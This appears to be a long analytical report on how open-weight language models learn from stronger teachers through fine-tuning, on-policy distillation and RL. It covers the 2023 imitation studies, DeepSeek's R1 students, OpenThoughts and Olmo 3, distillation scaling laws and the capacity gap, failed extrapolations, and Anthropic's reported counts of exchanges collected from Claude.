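When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing. SFT on some of a rival model's worked solutions before RL begins may help the student occasionally solve a type of problem it never solved before. Beren considers this convenient but not essential. A developer can also sample many attempts from the student, keep the rare successes and fine-tune on those, which takes more computation. The Olmo team ran RL directly on its base model to study how RL works without the earlier training stages.

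In RL, a rival model's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts, because RL estimates how changing the student's probabilities would change its average reward over text the student itself would generate. In principle, a developer could correct for this by weighting each answer by the student's probability of generating it divided by the rival's. But an outsider does not know the closed model's probabilities, and the correction breaks down over long answers anyway. If the ratio is 0.9 at every token, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Xiaomi had to guard against a small mismatch even within its own system, where the generation and training software gave slightly different probabilities. Its engineers discarded tokens for which the two probabilities differed too much.

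A developer can still use a rival's model in reinforcement learning to score the student's attempts, which requires only an ordinary interface to that model. Lambert doubts that this helps much, because the scores are noisy and the strongest models cost too much to use at that scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its own models to judge their answers.

### Merging specialist teachers

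RL on mathematics, coding and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one skill at the expense of another, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Several developers therefore train a separate specialist for each field and then combine them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer y to prompt x and minimises the average of

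Σ_t Σ_i w_i(x) D_KL(p ‖ q_i),

where D_KL is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher at position t, q_i is the distribution of teacher i, and the weight w_i(x) sets how much that teacher counts for the prompt. Often one teacher gets all the weight. In the training of Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters, each prompt went to exactly one of twelve specialists, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.

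DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4 and found that the one-token version, which takes less compute, made training unstable. It instead compared the full distributions, which have more than 100,000 probabilities at each position. Storing these would have taken too much space, so DeepSeek saved each teacher's final internal state and recomputed the probabilities from it. Only the company that owns a closed model can use this method with that model.

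On the six tests where MiMo-V2-Flash's best teacher was trained with RL, the merged student beat the teacher on five and finished 0.8 points below it on the other. On BrowseComp, a web research test where the best teacher was trained with SFT, the student finished 6.3 points below it. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found a similar pattern with a much smaller student, which recovered the skill of an RL-trained finance teacher but struggled to learn from SFT-trained teachers for medicine and tool use. A likely reason is that RL mostly strengthens behaviour a model already shows sometimes, while SFT can add behaviour that the student never produces, and a teacher can only reward text that the student writes.

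Evidence is mixed on whether merging needs the on-policy method. *MOPD* (2026) reports that the method beat the next-best way of combining skills by 5.5 points on a normalised scale. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed teacher text did just as well, and averaging the models' weights recovered most of the gain. If that study is right, having only the teacher's text is less of a disadvantage for outsiders than it seems. Practice also varies. Microsoft, for example, combined the specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on their traces.

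### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Lambert says that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. When Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the finished Qwen3-8B was a slightly better teacher than Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size.

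A teacher's closeness to the student seems to matter as well as its ability. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures closeness by counting how many of each model's most likely tokens overlap at the same point in the student's text. When the overlap is low, the student has trouble using the teacher's corrections. *MOPD* similarly found that training was stable only when the teachers shared the student's origin. These experiments concern on-policy distillation, so they are only indirect evidence about SFT on a closed model's text. But together with Lambert's account, they make it unsafe to assume that each more capable frontier model will be a better teacher for open developers.

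The teacher can also be the same model as the student, but given extra information. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used this method for Composer 2.5, which it built from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common mistakes and inserted a hint at each one. Cursor then trained the model to write the same thing without the hint.

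## How much do students gain, and what fails to transfer?

Students gain most in mathematics and competition programming, where training on a few billion tokens of a teacher's reasoning can multiply a small model's score. They gain least in recalling facts. In 2023, by contrast, students trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly showed almost no gain in either kind of task.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

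In early 2023 the developers of Vicuna, a small open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs, claimed it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

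About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

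The raters seem to have been judging style. On prompts where ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The imitators also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone, so their wrong answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's correct ones. The team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not check them reliably, so the raters never saw answers in an area where running the program would have exposed many errors.

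Imitation worked much better when the training data resembled the test. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions with answers, similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts about the kind of people and things that have Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
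| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The targeted data closed seven points of the 13B model's eleven-point gap with ChatGPT, while the broad data lowered the model's score by five points. The model probably did not learn many new facts from the targeted data, since 6,000 short answers can cover only a small part of the test's possible questions. The team thinks a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge. Training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

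Gudibande et al. concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of imitation. But they tested only simple fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers, with base models much weaker than ChatGPT's. They also expected that a developer whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behaviour.

### What changed with R1

The students that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025 started from stronger base models, and their training text included the teacher's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, nearly thirty times the largest amount in the 2023 study. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek sampled several answers from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of the examples but 92% of the tokens,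 because solutions in these fields are long.

DeepSeek fine-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set, without RL. It also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B by RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, to test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher.

| Test | 32B, RL only | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
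| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled student beat the other model on every test. Both models had the same starting point, as a table in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) confirms, so this is unusually direct evidence for the value of a teacher. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) makes a similar comparison with far less data. Its training set is R1's unfiltered answers to 920 past AIME problems, and about one in seven of those answers was wrong.

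DeepSeek's comparison doesn't show which method takes less compute overall, because the student's total excludes the compute used to train R1. It also tests only one RL recipe, and other groups have since tried to make RL work better on small models.

A developer can use both distillation and RL. Skywork applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled 32B student and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 72.6% to 79.7%, almost exactly R1's score. The score of a specialised version of the 7B student rose from 55.5% to 69.8%. A student's score straight after fine-tuning is therefore lower than its developer can eventually reach, and the final score includes gains from RL that did not come from the teacher's text.

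The Hindustan Times reported another gain, from 14.6% to 45.8% on "a popular mathematics test", for a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples. It attributes the figures to a study published in July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but does not name the study, the model or the test. The number of examples matches R1's dataset, but DeepSeek did not publish a score of 45.8% for any of its R1 students. A gain of this size is plausible, but it adds little to DeepSeek's own results because the test and the starting model are unidentified.

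### Which data and which teacher

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to learn what makes a good set of reasoning examples. They changed one step of the data pipeline at a time, usually fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the relevant tests. Sampling up to 16 answers per question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a wide mixture.

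None of the team's methods for filtering out bad answers helped significantly. But Lambert's textbook calls such filtering crucial, so its value may depend on the teacher and the task. If wrong answers do little harm, the student may be learning how to work through problems more than particular solutions.

The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, all with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, compared with 24.0% for its starting model and 42.9% for DeepSeek's R1 student of the same size.

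Some of OpenThinker3-7B's lead over DeepSeek's student depends on who did the testing. Guha and colleagues report a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, based on their own measurement of 33.2% for DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek reports 49.1% for the same model, which would shrink the lead to 4.6 points. Ettinger and colleagues later tested both models on GPQA in their own set-up and found DeepSeek's student ahead, 54.4% to 47.6%. The mathematics result is more reliable, since OpenThinker3-7B led on AIME 2025 by 15 points in the original tests and by 17 in the later ones.

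A small dataset can be enough for a good result in mathematics. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists datasets ranging from 1,000 questions to 3.2 million worked solutions. The model trained on 1,000 questions, s1-32B, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition problems by up to 27%. A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. This fits the view from 2023 that fine-tuning brings out what a model learned in pretraining, and by 2025 base models had learned more.

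### Olmo 3 and the limits of imitation

Olmo 3 shows what happens after a student has learned most of what it can from its teachers' text. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B version on about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B supplied most of the reasoning traces for mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and R1 supplied those for chat and safety. Like the R1 and OpenThoughts students, Olmo 3 learned to reason from open-weight teachers, so its results are only indirect evidence about distilling a closed frontier model.

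After this stage, further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3-32B made the student worse, even though Qwen3-32B was stronger than the student on most of the team's tests. The same traces helped when the team paired them with answers from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and trained the student to prefer the better answer in each pair. The 32B student scored 66.2% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning, 70.7% after this preference training, and 78.1% after a long run of RL, which put it above Qwen3-32B's 70.9%.

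Olmo 3 reached these scores after training on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3-32B. Epoch AI treats the sixfold difference as an upper bound on the efficiency gained from distillation in this case, since distillation was only one part of the pipeline. The Olmo team also put much work into selecting its pretraining data.

Even the sixfold figure is probably too high. Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap. In their main table, the final version beats Qwen3-32B on 7 of 16 tests and is about ten points behind on GPQA. Olmo 3 would probably have needed more training to match Qwen3-32B across these tests, which would reduce the saving.

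### Mathematics improves, factual recall does not

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a useful comparison for DeepSeek's 32B student because Alibaba made it from the same base model with its own post-training. Ettinger and colleagues tested both models under the same settings.

| Ability | Test | Alibaba's version | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2025 | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| Logic puzzles | ZebraLogic | 24.1 | 69.4 |
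| Competition programming | LiveCodeBench | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| Basic programming | MBPP+ | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| Academic knowledge | MMLU | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| Recall of facts | PopQA | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Following precise instructions | IFBench | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 81.9 | 26.2 |

Students gain most on problems that a model can solve by reasoning at length. Reasoning can't produce a name or date that the model never learned, and R1 itself was only slightly better at factual recall than DeepSeek's V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, V3 scored 24.9% and R1 scored 30.1%. On AIME 2024, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

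The losses in chat and instruction following may have a simpler cause. Alibaba had trained its version for these skills, while general conversation made up only about 6% of the tokens in DeepSeek's set. The distilled student may never have acquired these skills, so the losses don't show that distillation can't transfer them.

An experiment from Olmo 3's development supports this explanation. The team started with a mix of 100,000 mathematics, code and science examples, then added as many as 100,000 examples of following precise instructions. The score on IFEval, which tests that skill, rose from 35.7 to 70.4. The mathematics score stayed the same, and one of two programming scores fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The academic knowledge score rose by almost 12 points, so the gains extended beyond the trained skill, but instruction following improved by far the most.

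*Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) covers 27 kinds of task and finds similarly concentrated gains. Distillation helped most with complex mathematical calculation, where scores improved by an average of 63%.

### New problems and long tasks

A gain could come from memorising the kinds of question on a particular test, so Guha and colleagues kept four tests out of their pipeline experiments and ran them only at the end. The student's scores rose from 8.0% to 53.3% and from 2.0% to 42.7% on the two mathematics tests, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on newer programming problems. These gains are far too large for memorised questions to be a likely explanation.

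The score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on the remaining test, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. None of the nine models compared scored above 13%, so the test was probably too hard to show whether a 7B model had improved.

The gains seem to carry over less well to unfamiliar kinds of problem. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, OpenThinker3-7B was 11 points behind the similarly sized Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 but 50 points behind on ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. Its training examples covered mathematics, code and science, with no separate set of logic puzzles. DeepSeek's 32B student did much better on ZebraLogic, but its training set contained about 10,000 logic examples, and its teacher, R1, had also trained on puzzles of this type. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that a student can extend its teacher's reasoning to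 new kinds of problem.

Students may also lose more than their teachers on fresh problems. The AIME 2025 exam took place after R1's release. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 75% of it, about five points less than on the 2024 exam, while the 32B student fell by 14 points in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. But the exams contain few problems, and the two figures come from different testers.

None of these experiments measured how well students learn long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and reacts to the results over many steps. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science and programming contests. Nearly all of its 800,000 examples are a single question and answer, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. R1 was also a weak teacher for agentic work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, it scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0%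 for V3.

Indirect evidence suggests that these skills are harder to transfer. GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on AISI's long cyber exercises than on its narrow tasks, although nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of the model's training data came from a teacher. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, expects that open developers will still need their own training environments and large-scale RL to make models reason well across many settings. Errors also tend to build up when a student has learned by imitating long answers, which probably makes these skills harder to transfer too.

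### What developers achieve with their own teachers

OpenAI can train its small models on its large models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which outsiders do not get. Small closed models therefore give an idea of how much of the gap between student and teacher comes from restricted access and how much from the student itself.

Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's "mini" models, judging by their speed, have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But human preferences also made the imitation models of 2023 look better than they were, and Epoch AI considers the GPT-5 comparison a bit optimistic. The mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling a lot of knowledge.

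OpenAI has every advantage an outsider lacks, so restricted access cannot be the main reason for that weakness. A smaller model probably has less room to store facts. An open-weight student as large as its teacher would avoid this limit, but it would still have to learn the facts in pretraining, which is the expensive part of training.

Ettinger and colleagues think the small Qwen3 models beat Olmo 3 7B on knowledge tests mainly because Alibaba distilled them from its largest model. Qwen3-8B leads by 85.4% to 77.8% on MMLU and by 57.7% to 46.2% on GPQA, but only by 24.3% to 23.7% on PopQA, which tests plain recall. If distillation is the cause, it helped with exam questions, which a model can partly reason about, but hardly at all with recall. Qwen3 was also pretrained on many more tokens, which may also explain the lead.

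### How much one score says about the rest

DeepSeek's smallest student, an open model with 1.5B parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best closed models of the previous autumn, scored 16.0%. On GPQA Diamond, however, the student scored 33.8% and Claude scored 65.0%.

Averaging over more tests reduces this problem, but the result depends on how the tests are weighted. Across all 16 tests in Ettinger and colleagues' main table, DeepSeek's 32B student beats Alibaba's version by an average of 11 points. On the four mathematics tests alone, it leads by 32 points. If each of the six fields counts equally, the lead falls to less than 2 points, mainly because the single chat test then counts as much as all of mathematics. Without chat, the lead is 13 to 16 points, depending on whether fields or tests count equally.

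A single score such as the ECI works well when abilities rise together. A high mathematics score is a reasonable sign of strength elsewhere for a model that improved mainly through broader pretraining, but a weaker one for a student whose training text was 92% mathematics and code. An open model with the same index score as a closed one may therefore be behind on abilities that the index hardly tests. In that case, forecasts based on the index would put the date of matching too early for those abilities.

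## Can the gains be extrapolated to larger students and stronger teachers?

Researchers can predict a student's results quite accurately when it learns from a teacher's full probabilities during pretraining. But outsiders who distill a closed model get only its text, and forecasters care about scores on hard tasks, where extrapolation is much less reliable. For example, extrapolating from DeepSeek's smaller R1 students predicts that the largest student will beat R1 at competition mathematics, but that student scores seven points lower than R1.

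### A formula for the student's loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. The loss here is the cross-entropy on ordinary text, and lower is better. A loss of 2.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 9%. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted such a law for distillation, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only by matching their teachers' probabilities.

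The law builds on one for ordinary pretraining, in which a model with N parameters trained on D tokens reaches a loss of

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For a student with N_S parameters trained on D_S tokens, the distillation law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′.

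L_T is the teacher's loss. L̃_S, given by the first formula, is the loss the student would reach on the same amount of data without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

Everything after the first L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match. The square bracket falls to almost zero if the teacher is much weaker than the student would be on its own, so the student's loss ends up close to the teacher's.

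The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training data because the team found that they affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The team fitted the formula to 697 training runs, and it predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. When they fitted it only to students with losses above 2.3, it predicted the stronger students' losses about as accurately.

### When a stronger teacher makes the student worse

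Putting the published constants into the formula shows how a student's loss depends on its teacher. Both students in this calculation train on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's loss | Student with 198 million parameters | Student with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| 2.4 | 2.64 | 2.42 |
| 2.2 | 2.58 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.54 | 2.28 |
| 1.9 | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| 1.7 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
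| 1.5 | 2.69 | 2.29 |

As the teacher gets stronger, each student improves up to a point and then gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The best teacher has a loss of about 1.9 for the smaller student and 1.7 for the larger one, so a larger student can make use of a stronger teacher. It also needs a stronger teacher to benefit, because a teacher with a loss of 2.4 helps the smaller student but harms the larger one.

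The last two rows are extrapolations. Under the law for ordinary pretraining, even the largest model and dataset in the study would give a teacher with a loss of about 1.9. The law's 1% error is about 0.025 in loss, which is larger than the smaller student's improvement when its teacher's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The formula therefore cannot locate the best teacher precisely, although the capacity gap also appears in the measured losses.

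Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simple mathematical model. The function to be learned is a sum of many components. The teacher can represent the first m and the student the first n, and each has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. Adding components to the teacher helps the student until m equals n. After that, the teacher uses some of its limited total for components the student cannot represent, which shrinks its coefficients on the components the student can represent. The student then copies these smaller coefficients.

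In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler rule, that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student. They took GPT-2 and Pythia models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, cut out the least important parts to make smaller students, and trained each student partly on the original model's probabilities. A straight line fits the sizes of the best teacher-student pairs almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

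The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students were fixed fractions of their teachers and the best fraction was always around 40%, so the pairs had to lie close to a line. Producing a student of a given size also meant cutting more from a larger teacher, so some of the harm may come from the cutting. The same problem affects a test at a larger scale, in which a 3B student cut from LLaMA 2 7B scored 28.5% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and one cut from the 13B version scored 26.8%.

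Later work supports the rule only in part. Busbridge and colleagues treat it as a special case that applies when every teacher is trained on the most efficient amount of data for its size. A teacher's size then predicts its loss, so a rule about size works. But the student's result depends on the teacher's loss, and a small teacher trained on much more data can have the same loss as a larger one.

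It is unclear whether the capacity gap matters for students trained on text. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might not, because text carries less of the teacher's knowledge than probabilities do. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, about 25 times as many as its smallest student has, yet that student improved greatly at mathematics. However, a smaller teacher might have worked better, and DeepSeek did not report results for the same student with one.

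### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

Distillation gets a student to a given loss with less training, but Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining always catches up if the budget is large enough. A teacher changes how the student learns, not what a network of that size can represent. With unlimited data, the two methods reach the same loss if the student has the best teacher for its size, and distillation ends up worse with any other teacher. For larger students, distillation keeps its advantage up to larger budgets.

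The result also depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher. A developer who would train a teacher for just one student would do better to pretrain the student directly. Distillation saves computation if the teacher has other uses or already exists, as it does for an open developer learning from a closed model. The paper gives savings of about a quarter for a 500-million-parameter student and about half for a 10-billion-parameter one. It labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but elsewhere it finds no saving in that case, so they probably apply to an existing teacher.

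The savings in computation shrink as the student approaches the lowest loss possible for its size, and close to that limit distillation takes more computation than ordinary pretraining. The team suggests that a developer could begin with distillation and switch to ordinary pretraining later. A forecaster who measures the savings on lightly trained students will overestimate them for models trained close to their limits.

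### What the law does not cover

Busbridge and colleagues did not test the law on students that learn from a teacher's text. They expect their broader findings to hold for such students, but say they cannot be sure and that this should be checked. One of their experiments suggests that the form of the training signal matters a lot. When they kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, the student's loss rose by 0.11, which is about as much as the smaller student in the table gains when its teacher improves from 2.4 to 1.9. Mixing in some ordinary training on real text removed almost all of this increase.

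The loss may also be a poor predictor of the abilities being forecast. It closely tracked scores on simple English tests, but most of the models did little better than chance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on how a lower loss translates into better mathematics, let alone better performance on long tasks with tools.

Reinforcement learning (RL) creates a further problem, because it can greatly change a teacher's usefulness without lowering its loss on web text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the V3 base model using RL alone. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training rewarded correct answers in the right format, so there is little reason to expect that R1-Zero also became better at predicting web pages. The models before and after RL could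 therefore have similar L_T but differ greatly as teachers of mathematics.

### A trend line that fails on R1's students

The four Qwen students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are the obvious series to extrapolate. They range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and learned from the same R1 examples. Epoch AI uses their scores to show that distillation works less well for smaller students.

Suppose a forecaster had seen only the three smaller students and plotted their AIME 2024 scores against the logarithm of size. A line through the 1.5B and 14B scores rises by 12.7 points each time size doubles. The line gives 57.0% for the 7B student, which scored 55.5%. The fit looks good, so the forecaster extends the line to 32B.

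| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Line at 32B | Actual 32B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 84.8% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.8% | 49.1% | 59.1% | 68.5% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

The fit spans more than three doublings of student size, and the extrapolation covers little more than one. Even so, the prediction for AIME is twelve points too high and exceeds the teacher's score. On MATH-500 the prediction also exceeds the teacher's score, though only slightly. On GPQA it stays below the teacher's score but is six points too high.

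Measurement error could explain most of the GPQA miss. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports an average GPQA score of 67.5% for the 32B student over at least 29 test runs, a point below the prediction. The smaller students might also score higher under the same set-up, which would change the prediction, so GPQA is weak evidence for or against extrapolation. The evidence for the AIME failure is stronger. Single runs ranged from 60% to 80% because the exam has only 30 problems, but the average was about 71%.

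A forecast based on only a few test runs would be even more uncertain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports AIME 2024 scores of 28.7% for the 1.5B student, with an error of 4.8 points, and 52.3% for the 7B student, with an error of 6.3 points. If the 1.5B and 14B scores each had an error of five points, the prediction for 32B would have an error of about seven points, even if the scores did follow a straight line.

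The students also started from different kinds of model. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B students on Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the 14B and 32B students on the general Qwen2.5 series. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports that before distillation, the 7B mathematics model scored 10.8% on one set of problems, while the general 14B model scored 6.2% despite being twice the size.

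This difference probably doesn't explain the failure on AIME. With a general starting model, the 1.5B student would probably have scored lower, making the line steeper and the prediction for 32B even higher. On GPQA the effect could be the opposite. A model specialised in mathematics may know less science, so a general 1.5B student might have scored higher, making the line flatter and its prediction closer to DeepSeek's result.

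### Choosing a different curve

A straight line eventually predicts scores above 100%, so the natural correction is an S-shaped curve, and the forecaster has to choose the score at which it levels off. The three curves below all pass through the AIME scores of the 1.5B and 14B students.

| Curve | 7B (actual 55.5%) | 32B (actual 72.6%) | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 57.0% | 84.8% | 105.6% |
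| S-curve levelling off at 100% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| S-curve levelling off at R1's 79.8% | 60.7% | 75.5% | 78.5% |

Limiting scores to 100% barely helps, as the second curve still puts the 32B student above R1. The third curve comes much closer at 32B, but only because the forecaster assumed its limit in advance, and it has the worst error at 7B. Four data points are too few to choose between the curves, since each curve has two adjustable constants and the starting models differ. At 100B their predictions are 27 points apart.

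Size is ambiguous for the largest models. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the Qwen students use all of theirs. The 32B student is therefore about a twentieth of R1's size by total parameters, but almost as large by parameters used per token. Many leading open models are built like R1, so their position on the students' trend line depends on which count the forecaster uses.

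### The teacher as a ceiling

A student that imitated R1 perfectly would score the same as R1. More data or a larger model could bring a student closer to that score, but shouldn't take it higher. The scaling law has the same ceiling, because L_S approaches L_T as the student's size and data grow without limit. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero partly for a similar reason, arguing that copying human reasoning would cap the model at the level of the human examples.

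Students can outperform their teachers if their training goes beyond imitation. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 40% of the time. If the developer has a way to check answers, it can sample four for each problem and keep only the correct ones. The training set will then contain a correct solution to 87% of the problems, and the student will imitate only the teacher's successes.

Voting can also help a student beat its teacher, and it needs no answer key. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. A student that learned to give the majority answer on its first attempt would beat its teacher's single attempts by almost nine points. RL after distillation can also improve a student further, as it did for Olmo 3.

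Even pure imitation sometimes produces a student that beats its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw this when the student was larger than the teacher and the training data was limited. With more data, the student's loss rose back toward the teacher's loss, L_T. Their formula cannot reproduce this effect because it always adds a positive term to L_T.

For students trained mainly by imitation, the teacher's score is a sensible upper limit unless the forecaster can say where the extra ability would come from. The limit applies separately to each ability, so a student could beat its teacher in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and stay below it in areas where the teacher's mistakes are hard to filter out.

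### When the teacher and data change

The R1 series varies only the student, so it doesn't show how the gains change when the teacher improves. But open developers get new teachers with every generation of closed models, and they also change their data. A trend across student sizes in one generation can therefore underestimate the gains in the next.

*ScaleDiff* (2025), published eight months after R1, describes a 7B student that averaged 73.0% on AIME 2024. R1's 7B student scored 53.0% in the same comparison. The new student reached the level of R1's 32B student with less than a quarter of the parameters. *ScaleDiff* also reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on two other sets of distilled data raised its score from 11.3% to 62% and 63%. These two students scored nine or ten points higher than R1's 7B student, though they were the same size and started from a closely related model.

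The improvement can't be credited to stronger teachers alone, because the choice of problems and the number of examples changed too. A stronger teacher also doesn't always produce a better student. In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 was the stronger model. To extrapolate to the next generation of closed models, we would need results for the same student trained on the same questions by several teachers of increasing strength, but the R1 series has only one teacher.

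## How much of open models' progress is owed to distillation?

Published estimates suggest that, without distillation, Chinese models would be about twice as far behind American ones. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, so these estimates also bear on open models. The estimates come mainly from comparing each side's computing power, because no developer appears to have published results for a leading open model trained both with and without a closed teacher. Lambert and Beren, who both train models, think distillation matters less than many people claim.

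### The volumes Anthropic reports

Anthropic published most of the public figures on how much text developers have collected from closed models, releasing counts in February, June and September 2026. Interconnects quotes the February figures, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives the June figure, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* give the September figures.

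| Anthropic's report | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million |
| September | Five companies, including Alibaba | over 180 million |

These figures are allegations by an interested party. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. SCSP, an American think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. The counts could also be too low, since they cover only Claude and only the accounts Anthropic detected.

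The rows for Alibaba should not be added together, because the periods may overlap. The June figure covers 22 April to 5 June and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, while the September figure covers three months and averages about 1.6 million a day. The rate may have risen because Alibaba was collecting faster or because Anthropic had become better at detecting the collection.

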